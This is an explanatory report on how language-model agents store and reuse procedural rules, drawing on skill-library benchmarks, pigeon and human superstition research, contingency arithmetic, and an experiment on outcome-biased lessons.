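# Risks of Agents Generalizing Procedural Rules Learned in Narrow Contexts

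## How agents store procedures and reuse them

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reading the result, and choosing the next action. The prompts, tools and code around the model make up the harness. Many agents keep written procedures from one task to the next, such as a sentence of advice, a list of steps or a short program. People write some of these, but agents increasingly write their own after a task has gone well and reuse them later. Reusing procedures saves effort and often raises success rates, but a procedure that worked in one place can do damage in another, and some saved procedures never worked.

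Agents keep procedures in text because the model has no memory of its own. Its knowledge sits in its weights, the numbers that training sets, and the weights stay fixed while the agent works. Whatever the agent finds out during a session is gone afterwards unless the harness writes it down. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, express the choice of an action at step t as

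aₜ ~ π_θ(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, I for the fixed instructions, oₜ for what the agent observes at time t, and mₜ for what the harness has retrieved from memory. Lessons from earlier tasks enter through mₜ. Retraining could put them into θ instead, but that is expensive. Storing them in a text file costs almost nothing, and a person can read and correct the file. But a retrieved lesson affects the next action even if no one has checked it.

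### The life of a rule

Suppose an agent keeps the books for several companies, including a wholesaler in Leeds. The wholesaler's bank supplies transaction files with the month first in each date, but its accounting software expects the day first. The agent tries to import a file containing a payment dated 03/17/2026. The software reads 17 as the month, rejects the file and returns only the message "import failed". The agent rewrites the dates in day-month order, and the second import succeeds. The full record of the agent's observations, its actions and the result is called a trajectory.

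The agent then receives a success signal. For the bookkeeping agent, this is a message from the software; for other agents, it may come from a test suite or a satisfied user. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read the trajectory and label it a success or a failure, without a correct answer to compare it against. In each case, the signal applies to the whole attempt and doesn't show which actions mattered.

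The agent writes a lesson from the trajectory: "Convert dates to day-month order before import." This is a rule, a stored instruction about how to act. Several such steps can form a skill, a reusable procedure that the agent loads when it judges that a task calls for it. The lesson lacks an applicability condition, a statement of when to use it, such as "when the bank writes the month first and the ledger requires the day first".

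The harness then stores the rule, often in a skill library, which the agent keeps between tasks. Someone should then decide the rule's scope, the set of tasks it may be applied to. Extending a rule from the tasks where it worked to a wider set is called promotion, and a careful system would require a test, or gate, first. Many systems have no such separate step. Ouyang and colleagues simply add each new lesson to the store. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Hermes Agent, a harness from Nous Research, edits its skills without a test by default. If the bookkeeping agent has one library for all its clients, the Leeds rule applies to every client as soon as it is stored, even though nobody chose that scope.

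Retrieval usually works by similarity. The harness turns the description of the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the stored items with the closest embeddings. "Import the March bank file into the ledger" is much the same sentence for a client in Leeds as for one in Chicago, so when a distributor in Chicago sends its file for the first week of March, the agent retrieves the rule and swaps the day and month. The Chicago bank and the Chicago software both put the month first, so the dates needed no conversion. A payment of March 4, written 03/04, becomes 04/03 and is recorded in April, and a payment of March 1 is recorded in January. Every payment except those of March 3 gets the wrong date. The software reports no error because no day in the file is above 7, so every converted date is still valid.

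The last stage is retirement, the removal of a rule from use. Someone has to notice the misdated payments and trace them to a line of text from another company's job. Even then, deleting the rule does not correct the Chicago ledger. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored material than on governing or discarding it. It calls validation "the missing gate" and rollback "the rarest capability". One exception is *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which treats adding, revising and deleting procedures as ordinary parts of running a procedural memory.

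### Superstitious rules and overgeneralized rules

As described so far, the Leeds rule is a good rule in Leeds because the conversion made the import work there. In Chicago, the agent overgeneralized by using the rule outside the conditions under which it works.

Suppose instead that the Leeds software can work out the date order of any file itself, and the import failed because a colleague had the ledger open. The colleague closed it while the agent was rewriting the dates. The trajectory shows the same failure, conversion and success as before, and the agent writes the same lesson. This time the rule is superstitious, meaning that it gets credit for a success it did not cause.

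The damage in Chicago is the same in both stories, so it cannot show which fault the rule has. Rerunning the Leeds import with the original dates, and with nobody else in the ledger, would show this. If the import fails, the conversion was necessary and the rule needs its missing condition restored. If it succeeds, the rule is superstitious and should be deleted, because there is no condition to restore. Restricting a superstitious rule to the Leeds client would end the harm in Chicago, but the agent would keep converting dates in Leeds indefinitely, and each successful import would seem to confirm the rule.

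### From game programs to written lessons

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential skill library for an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 wrote small programs for tasks such as crafting a stone shovel, and was prompted to make each one "generic and reusable." The harness ran each program and returned any errors to the model for another try, up to four rounds. If a separate GPT-4 instance judged the task complete, the harness saved the program in the library with a short description. For each new task, the harness fetched the five programs with the closest descriptions.

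Starting in a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in an average of 19 rounds of prompting with its library of programs and 36 without it. But every Minecraft world has the same recipes, so a program for making a shovel depends on conditions that hold in all of them, which is not true of a rule about one company's dates.

Other systems stored natural language instead of code. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) summarizes two of them. Reflexion keeps the agent's written reflections on one attempt for use in the next, and ExpeL distills many trajectories into insights that guide later episodes. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) similarly derived common routines from records of past web-browsing tasks and added them to the agent's memory as guidance.

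ReasoningBank also learns from failures, storing pitfalls to avoid alongside strategies that worked. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the content. Ouyang and colleagues tested it with three 2025 models on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation shopping, forum and software-hosting sites. Success rates were 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points higher than for the same agents without memory. Agent Workflow Memory did less well in the same test, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored slightly lower than the agent without memory (40.8% against 41.7%). The agents gathered their lessons on the same websites where they used them, so the gains mostly reflect reuse in a familiar setting rather than transfer to a new one.

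Fang and colleagues compared storing whole trajectories with storing short abstract scripts. Giving GPT-4o both kinds of memory raised its success rate on unseen household tasks in a text simulation from 42% to 78% and cut the average number of steps from 24 to 15. In travel planning, GPT-4o's plans showed more common sense with both kinds of memory, but its score for meeting the traveler's hard constraints fell from 12.9 to 9.8.

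### Skill files

Most current agents keep skills as ordinary files. Anthropic introduced its Agent Skills format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, report that every major harness now ships with skills. A skill in this format is a folder with a text file named SKILL.md inside it. The official document, Agent Skills' *Specification*, sets out the parts:

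| Part | Required? | What it holds | When the agent loads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Up to 64 characters | At start-up |
| Description | Yes | What the skill does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters | At start-up |
| License, compatibility, metadata, allowed tools | No | Terms of use, software the skill needs, free labels, tools it may run | With the body |
| Body | Yes | Instructions, in any form | When the agent picks the skill |
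| Folders for scripts, references and assets | No | Code, longer documentation, templates | When a step needs them |

This staged loading lets an agent have a large library of skills without filling its working context, because it loads about a hundred tokens (word fragments) per skill at start-up. The agent therefore chooses a skill by its name and description alone.

The Leeds rule would make a valid skill. Its name could be "bank-import", its description could be "Prepares bank files for import into a ledger. Use when importing transactions", and its body could be the one sentence about dates. The format has no required field for the tasks a skill came from, evidence that it worked, or cases where an agent should not use it. A careful author will put that information in the body.

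Agents already write some of the procedures they store. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* advises users to have Claude, the company's model, record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as they work together. The company also hopes to let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

### How much skills help, and who writes them

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how skills affect agents' performance. Agents attempt each automatically checked task without skills, then with skills that people wrote and reviewers vetted. Some agents also attempt it with skills that a model wrote. The first version, from February 2026, tested GPT-5.2, four Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models, and Gemini 3 Pro and Flash. The current version covers fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini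 3.1 Pro.

| | February 2026 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scored | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Average pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Average pass rate with human-curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain from curated skills, in points | +16.2 | +16.6 |
| Tasks where curated skills lowered the pass rate | 16 | 13 |
| Change from model-written skills, in points | −1.3 (average of five combinations) | −8.1, −11.3 and −11.5 (three combinations) |

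The two columns do not show a trend because the tasks changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, and so did the procedure for model-written skills. Some later papers, including *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), give the February result for model-written skills as 0.0, but the measured average was −1.3, which Li and colleagues summarized as no benefit.

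The negative numbers support only limited conclusions. In the current version, one session writes the skill under orders not to solve the task, and a fresh session then attempts the task with the skill available. The skills therefore contain a model's assumptions about a kind of task, not steps drawn from a successful attempt. In ten of twelve audited runs with OpenAI's and Google's harnesses, the agent never opened the skill, so bad advice cannot explain those results.

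When an agent did read one, the outcome could look a lot like Chicago. For a task about computing an object's mass from a 3D scan, the model-written skill declared that the coordinates were in millimeters and built in a conversion. Both agents that received it ran the script without question and gave a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, with every other step correct. The human-written skill warned against exactly that assumption. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the case is better evidence of unquestioning use than of a plain mistake.)

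Newer studies of finance tasks found similar results. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports that curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528. With skills the models wrote themselves, the average was 0.371, a difference from the baseline that could be due to chance. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents rarely became more accurate with self-written skills, even though they loaded them in 97.7% of episodes (excluding one model), so failure to load the skills can't explain that result.

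Human-curated skills don't always help either, and their average result probably overstates the benefit of typical skills. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality, with a mean score of 10.1 out of 12, whereas the roughly two million public skills they counted average about 6.2. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 31 public web development skills on four models and found that they lowered the average pass rate by 1.3% to 4.2%. Only 17% to 36% of skill-project pairings showed any gain.

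Curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks in the current SkillsBench, but a few of these drops may be noise. Each task had 54 runs per condition, and the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer passes. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence that skills can cause failures in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*. They traced 125 failed runs to particular skills by finding, for each, a run of the same task that passed without the skill or with a different one.

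## How chance rewards create habits in animals and people

In the superstitious version of the Leeds story, an import succeeds just after the agent does something irrelevant, and the agent credits that action. Psychologists have studied this kind of error in animals since the 1940s. They have long disagreed about how much of a useless habit comes from coincidence and how much from the learner's existing tendencies.

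### Skinner's pigeons

For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner kept pigeons hungry, at 75% of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. The bird's behavior had no effect on when the food came.

Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and the sixth made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. None of these movements was noticeable before the regular feedings began.

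Skinner explained the habits by accidental reinforcement. Reinforcement is the process by which a consequence, such as food, makes the behavior just before it more frequent. His account runs as follows:

1. The bird happens to be doing something when the hopper appears, such as turning left.
2. The food makes the bird more likely to turn left again, even though turning did not bring the food.
3. Since the bird now turns left more often, it is more likely to be turning left at the next feeding.
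4. The second coincidence strengthens the habit further, which makes a third more likely.

The loop depends on short intervals between feedings. Each time the bird turns and no food follows, the habit weakens a little, a process called extinction, and a long interval allows many unrewarded turns. A pigeon's behavior also becomes more varied as time passes after a meal, so after a long interval the bird is less likely to be doing what it was doing at the previous feeding. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although an established habit survived when he lengthened the interval to two minutes.

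One bird developed a habit of hopping sideways while food came once a minute. When Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he resumed the timed feeding. After he extinguished it a second time and resumed the feeding again, the bird walked around the cage instead and never returned to hopping. This change fits his account well, since a new series of coincidences could be expected to reinforce a different movement.

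Skinner compared such habits to the rituals card players use to change their luck, and to the way a bowler twists an arm and shoulder after releasing the ball. His explanation remains popular. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (Kansala, Cicek and colleagues, May 2026) uses it as the basis for a theory of why people feel they have free will.

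### What the birds brought with them

Skinner's evidence was thin. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that almost all of it was informal description, and that the only measurements came from the hopping bird. Two later teams systematically recorded many kinds of behavior and reached a different conclusion.

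In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) fed four pigeons regardless of what the birds did, over 72 to 137 daily sessions. Food came either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged about 8 seconds. Simmelhag recorded when each of 16 kinds of behavior occurred after a feeding. On the 12-second schedule, the birds spent the first several seconds on what the paper calls interim activities, such as turning, flapping their wings or moving along the wall. Six to eight seconds after a feeding, they began a "terminal response", which continued until the food came. All four birds eventually settled on the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the hopper.

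The way the birds came to peck is hard to reconcile with Skinner's loop. In the first sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the hopper opening, so this behavior coincided with food most often. By Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session, so earlier coincidences between pecking and food cannot explain the change. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that food arriving at predictable times brings out food-related behavior in advance, somewhat as Pavlov's dogs salivated before a meal, though they did not think this explained every case.

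Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments, most of them with four birds each, in a larger chamber. Nearly all the birds did much the same thing. They often circled away after eating, then came back to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts. Several of the experiments tested Skinner's explanation directly:

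| What accidental reinforcement predicts | What Timberlake and Lucas found |
|---|---|
| Different birds pick up different habits | Nearly all the birds shared one set of movements, which emerged within the first two sessions |
| A bird already trained to peck or turn keeps doing so, because free food keeps following it | Pecking and turning declined rapidly, and the usual wall movements replaced them |
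| After extinction, new coincidences create a new habit | The same wall movements returned |
| Food that truly depends on staying near the hopper makes birds stay there much more | No consistent increase |
| Birds do not develop a habit that costs them food | All four birds developed it anyway, and it later declined in three |

Moving the hopper to the middle of the floor changed the behavior more than any of these rewards did. Two of the four birds then circled the center of the chamber with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching the ground for scattered grain. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also describe a study in which chickens on a similar feeding schedule did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging.

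The two teams' results differed on pecking. Timberlake and Lucas saw hardly any at first, and got a limited amount only by using another strain of pigeon or training birds for 50 sessions. But both teams concluded that regular feeding brought out behavior the species already had, and that coincidence was not the main source of that behavior.

Skinner defended his finding in *Upon Further Reflection*, writing "I am quite sure of my original observation" and adding that he had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, questioned whether the critics had replicated the experiment, because they concentrated on behavior after it had settled down. Timberlake and Lucas acknowledged that Skinner may have watched his birds very early, when their behavior was more varied, but their own birds showed the common pattern almost from the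 start.

Skinner was right that free food at short intervals produces persistent behavior that has no effect on the food. Individual birds had recognizable styles, and those that had first learned to turn later moved about more than those that had learned to peck. Real consequences also mattered, since withholding food reduced the wall movements in most birds. Skinner's claim that chance pairings select the habit and keep it going is weaker. Ingvarsson and Fernandez reviewed experiments in which pigeons first earned food by pecking a key and then received it free at similar intervals. Pecking often fell to nearly zero, though food must sometimes have followed a peck. In several studies where pecking lasted, colored or flashing lights accompanied the feedings, and a light that regularly precedes food can make pigeons peck even without chance pairings of pecks and food.

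### People facing outcomes they cannot control

Lasting habits of this kind also seem uncommon in people. In an experiment Ono published in 1987, 20 undergraduates sat in front of three levers while rewards arrived on a schedule that the levers did not affect. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, only three developed consistent superstitious behavior.

A useless action persists more easily when it is performed alongside a useful one. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons, one that produced a reward about every 30 seconds and one that never did. Most people pressed both. The useless presses stopped when the experimenters imposed a delay after each switch between buttons, so that a reward could no longer come immediately after someone switched from the useless button to the working one. An agent's trajectory often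 has a similar mix of steps that mattered and steps that did not, all leading up to one success.

Mistaken beliefs about control are easier to produce than lasting habits. In *Superstition predicts perception of illusory control*, Griffiths, Shehabi and colleagues showed people a light bulb and a button on a screen. The bulb lit at random, equally often whether or not they pressed the button. According to PsyPost's *An altered perception of illusory control* (2018), 160 students took part, and those who scored higher on a measure of superstition were more likely to judge the button effective.

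Rare failures are especially misleading, because a precaution against something that hardly ever happens nearly always appears to work. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe experiments in which some people had to keep the word "bad" off a screen, though nothing they did affected it. Those who saw the word only every six minutes, or never, were more confident than people in the other groups that they had found a way to control it.

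A person can also pick up a useless habit by watching someone else. In *Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018), 38 people worked at a computer that showed a colored rectangle. Points arrived at irregular times while the rectangle was one color, whether or not anyone clicked, and never arrived while it was another. Ten people worked alone for three sessions. The other 28 formed four chains, two of six people and two of eight. The first person in each chain watched a confederate of the experimenters click only during the color that came with points, then took over the computer while the next person watched, and so on down the chain.

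Most of the people working alone lost interest in clicking. Their median click rate fell by about a third from the first session to the third, and their median rating of their own control fell from 5 out of 10 to 0. In the chains, people kept clicking after every replacement. In the two chains where the colors kept their meanings, everyone except the last person in one chain clicked only when the confederate would have. In the other two, the experimenters swapped the colors at each replacement, and people clicked during both colors. People later in a chain tended to click faster, and in the chains with swapped colors, a growing share of their clicks came in periods when no points could arrive.

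The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. Nobody watched the confederate and then worked alone for several sessions, so the effect of one persuasive example is hard to separate from the effect of repeatedly replacing people. Each person in a chain also worked for only one session, which left less time to give up. Still, a newcomer in a chain started from someone else's confident performance and had a few minutes to find out that it achieved nothing.

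### Why constant action hides its own effect

To know whether an action helps, a learner has to compare what happens with it and without it. Psychologists call the difference contingency, and write it ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

A positive value means that the outcome is more likely with the action, and zero means that the action makes no difference. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world* sets out how to calculate it from four counts:

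| | Outcome | No outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | a | b |
| **No action** | c | d |

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Suppose the Leeds software that can read dates in any order fails on one import in five because a colleague has the ledger open. The agent converts the dates before every import. After 100 imports it has 80 successes and 20 failures, so a is 80, b is 20, and c and d are zero. The first term is 0.80, and the second is 0/0, which is undefined.

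The true success rate without conversion is also 0.80, so ΔP is zero. But the agent would have the same record if that rate were 0.30, making conversion very useful (ΔP = +0.50), or 0.95, making it harmful (ΔP = −0.15). Even after converting 10,000 imports, the agent could estimate the success rate with conversion very precisely but would still have no evidence about the rate without it.

Occasionally skipping the conversion helps the agent only a little in learning whether it works. Suppose the conversion has no effect, imports succeed 80% of the time, and the agent skips the conversion on 5 imports out of 100. There is a 26% chance that at most three of those five succeed. If the other 95 succeed at the usual rate, the agent will then estimate that the conversion raises the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically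 stray, is 18 points. It would be 8 points if the agent skipped the conversion on half the imports.

The agent must also choose at random when to skip the conversion. Suppose it converts dates only when it retries a failed import. By then the colleague has often closed the ledger, so retries might succeed 95% of the time, compared with 80% for first tries. ΔP would then be +0.15, even though the conversion had no effect.

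In *Illusion of Control*, Matute (1996) exposed people to outcomes that did not depend on their actions. Those told to obtain the outcome acted at almost every opportunity and developed a strong illusion of control. Those told to behave scientifically and find out how much control was possible acted about half the time and correctly judged that they had none.

The illusion does not seem to depend on vanity. An earlier experiment had found it stronger when the possible cause was a person's own behavior, but the review *Illusions of causality* notes that the experiment did not report how often people acted, so frequent action could explain the result. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (2020), people tended to claim control when their actions and the outcomes happened to be correlated. Simulated learners that were sensitive to such correlations, and had no other bias, developed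 the same illusion, so the mechanism is not specific to people.

*Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* summarizes experiments in which people were most prone to see a causal link that didn't exist when both the supposed cause and the outcome were common. Someone who acts 95 times out of 100 and succeeds 80% of the time will see about 76 successes follow the action, even if the action has no effect. A competent agent that applies its rules to every task is usually in this position.

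Animals can better distinguish the effects of their own actions from chance when the situation lets them compare the two. Inside Science reports that in 1977 the psychologist Peter Killeen let pigeons indicate whether their own actions or chance had caused an event, and they scored as well as people did. Killeen later believed that birds go wrong when they have too little data or when prior beliefs mislead them.

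### When a false association pays

Learning that an action is useless takes time, and sometimes it is cheaper to go on acting. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko made this argument formally in 2009. In its simplest form, their model has an animal that notices one event and must decide whether to act as if another will follow. Let p be the probability that the two really are connected, b the benefit of acting if they are, and c the cost of acting. Natural selection favors acting when

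p × b > c

Their example is a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and must decide whether to run without knowing if it is a cat. Suppose running means losing one unit of feeding, and escaping a cat brings a benefit equal to 200 units. If one rustle in 100 is a cat, running brings an average benefit of 2 units and loses only 1, so the mouse should run every time, even though 99 of every 100 runs are unnecessary. If only one rustle in 400 is a cat, the average benefit is half a unit, which is less than the feeding lost, so the mouse should stay and eat.

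Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier had reached a similar conclusion in 2007, arguing that superstitions are a by-product of a good way of learning. A learner can accept a false connection or miss a real one, and trying to miss fewer real connections means accepting more false ones.

Both arguments address when false associations are worth having, but not how a particular one forms. The psychologist Bruce Hood told The Independent that Foster and Kokko's model "says nothing about the psychology of superstitious belief". Menon, in *Evolution of the Obvious*, objected that one false association may be a small burden but a hundred may not be. That objection is incomplete, because a hundred independent associations that each help on average also help in total. It holds if the burdens compound, as they would for an agent whose stored rules compete for limited space in its working context.

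The inequality is also easy to misapply to stored rules. If the bookkeeping agent considers only Leeds, converting the dates takes a fraction of a second, so even a tiny chance that it helps seems to justify keeping the rule. But c has to include the harm the rule does everywhere it is applied, and in Chicago it filled a ledger with wrong dates. The mouse can only run or stay, and cannot safely investigate the rustle, but the agent can often test its rule before using it. When the mistakes a test would prevent are worse than the time and effort it takes, acting on an unchecked association is no longer the best choice.

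### How far the comparison goes

The arithmetic of contingency holds for every learner, including software agents. An agent that uses a stored rule on every matching task can't learn from its successes whether the rule contributes to them. The findings on imitation and on the pigeons' existing behavior are less certain to apply to software agents. Four short chains of people clicking on rectangles make it plausible that useless procedures survive when one agent learns from another, but they don't show how often this would happen. The pigeons' useless behavior came largely from what pigeons already do around food, and a language model may similarly write lessons that come more from its training than from the trajectory it was given. The SkillsBench skill that assumed millimeters would be consistent with this, but only experiments on models can establish how common it is.

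Pigeons and software agents also keep their habits differently. Skinner's bird needed repeated feedings to acquire its hop, and when the food stopped it eventually quit, though that took 10,000 hops. A language model can write down a lesson after one lucky success, and the lesson then stays in the library without weakening, whether or not it is used, until someone removes it. A harness can also copy that lesson word for word to a thousand agents in a moment, while Benvenuti and colleagues' participants had to work out a habit by watching, and some of them changed it along the way.

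But a written rule is also much easier to examine than a habit. A person can read "Convert dates to day-month order before import" and ask what it is for. An engineer can then rerun the Leeds import without the rule, using a copy of the ledger from before the import, because repeated imports into the live ledger could enter each payment more than once. Skinner could not return his bird to the state it was in before it learned to hop to see whether food would still come without hopping.

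## How agents mistake luck and coincidence for causes

Luck or coincidence can lead an agent to credit a rule with a result the rule did not cause. The agent may write a lesson from a single run that went well or badly by luck. It may also be misled by a coincidence over many runs, where it succeeds more often when it uses the rule, but only because it tends to use the rule on tasks that would have gone well anyway. More runs will correct the error caused by luck but not the one caused by coincidence, because the correlation will look at least as convincing after ten thousand runs as after a hundred.

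### Lessons from a single run

A sound decision can have a bad result. If a shop picks a courier that delivers 90% of parcels on time over one that delivers 60% on time, and its parcel arrives late, the shop chose well but was unlucky. People still tend to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey called this error outcome bias in 1988.

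*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether language models make this error in the lessons they save for themselves. The experiment used 256 invented worlds. In each one, an agent regularly does a task, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, using either of two tools that do the same job at the same cost. A log gives each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki chose these numbers so that no single further result could change which tool was better. In half of the worlds, the log also stated that failures were independent one-off events.

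The test in each world had three steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent called one of the tools, and assigned the outcome, either a success or a passing error such as a server that was briefly unavailable. Every world had all four combinations of tool and outcome.
2. A language model read the script and wrote a lesson from it. It followed the instructions of ReasoningBank, the memory system described earlier, which has one set for successful runs and another for failed ones.
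3. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory, and named the tool it would call first in the next run.

The memory item could be the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same tool's run with the opposite result, a true but irrelevant fact about the task, or a bare order to use the worse tool. The new session could see the full log whichever item it got, so the lesson contained no evidence about the tools that the session lacked. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in all. On average, they chose the worse tool this often:

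| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant fact | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, success | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Better tool, failure | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Worse tool, success | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool, failure | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

News of a failure might put a model off a tool even with no lesson in memory. To allow for that, Nakayashiki calculated how much more the failure mattered when the model had the lesson than when it had the irrelevant fact. If W is the share of sessions that chose the worse tool, the measure is

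(W with lesson, after failure − W with lesson, after success) − (W with fact, after failure − W with fact, after success)

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. For the better tool, it is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 12.6.

The failure lessons did harm only when the better tool had just failed. When it had just succeeded, models given the same lessons chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs. No memory item restated the failure without giving advice, so the models may have been responding either to the advice or to reading about the failure twice.

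Part of the 11.2-point effect may not be error. The effect was 18.1 points in worlds where failures were not described as independent in the log. A recent failure in those worlds could reasonably be taken as a sign that the tool was still broken, so switching would be defensible. When failures were described as independent, the effect was 4.2 points, and those choices were plainly mistakes.

The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the four conditions used in the formula. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The effect in the other six models ranged from 10.5 points (Grok 4.7) to 35.2 (Qwen 3.8 Max).

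In one of Qwen's cases, the better backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 logged runs and the other in 196 of 365. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.7% to 84.4%. After the scripted failure, Qwen wrote that an agent should try the other tool "in the same run" when the first one fails, which is sensible advice for rescuing a run. The fresh session cited this guidance but ignored the "same run" condition and started a new run with the worse tool, which raised the chance of failure from 15% to 46%.

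Grok 4.7 made the same mistake in another world. It wrote a lesson to switch to another builder as soon as the first one failed, and the fresh session began the next run with the worse builder. The lesson also stated that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check". The session did not cite this claim, which is too general for a single failure to support. According to Nakayashiki, luck can mislead agents in two ways. A model may write advice against a tool that merely failed by chance, or a later session may apply sound advice in situations it does not cover. The study did not measure how often each happened. In other settings, *The Memory Trap* (Liang et al., 2026) found that agents overgeneralized both when they wrote memories and when they acted on them.

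Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a better lesson from the same kind of run. It noted that one failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the tool with the higher success rate.

A model that resists crude instructions may still follow its own bad lessons. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 obeyed the bare order to use the worse tool in only 0 and 4 of 1,024 answers each. Yet after an unlucky failure, their own lessons led them to the worse tool in 12.5% and 10.5% of worlds. Testing these two models only with planted orders would have missed the problem.

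### Unlucky failures and lucky successes

After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the same difference-in-differences was only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. Nakayashiki thus found almost nothing like the behavior of Skinner's pigeons, which supposedly kept up useless movements because food happened to follow them. The harm came instead from bad luck, which turned models away from the right choice.

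However, the result doesn't show that models are safe from lucky successes. Each session had a log with months of results for both tools, so the model could compare them and see that the lucky tool was worse. The bookkeeping agent in Leeds can't make such a comparison, because it converts the dates before every import. Nakayashiki did not test sessions without a log. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool ("the more reliable tool") but none for choosing the worse one. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed a trace of the pigeon's error. It chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds after reading its own lesson from a lucky success, and in none after reading the irrelevant fact.

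Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain why good and bad luck have different effects. After a failure, the model must first work out why the run failed and then propose ways to prevent it. These instructions assume that something was done wrong, so the model will tend to find a fault even when the cause was bad luck. When the worse tool happens to succeed, the log contains evidence against the lesson the model might draw from that success.

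Competent agents will also have more unlucky failures than lucky successes. Suppose an agent always calls the better of two tools, and that tool works 85% of the time. The agent will have about 15 unlucky failures in every 100 runs, and no lucky successes with the worse tool because it never calls that one. If the harness asks for a lesson after every failure, the agent will have about 15 chances to write down a reason for abandoning the better tool.

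Two changes to the instructions reduced the harm. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second used the same instruction for successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows the share of worlds in which each of the six most affected models chose the worse tool after an unlucky failure. With the irrelevant fact in memory, Qwen chose the worse tool in 4.3% of worlds and the other five models never did.

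| Model | Original instructions | One instruction for both outcomes | Three added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Average of all eleven models | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

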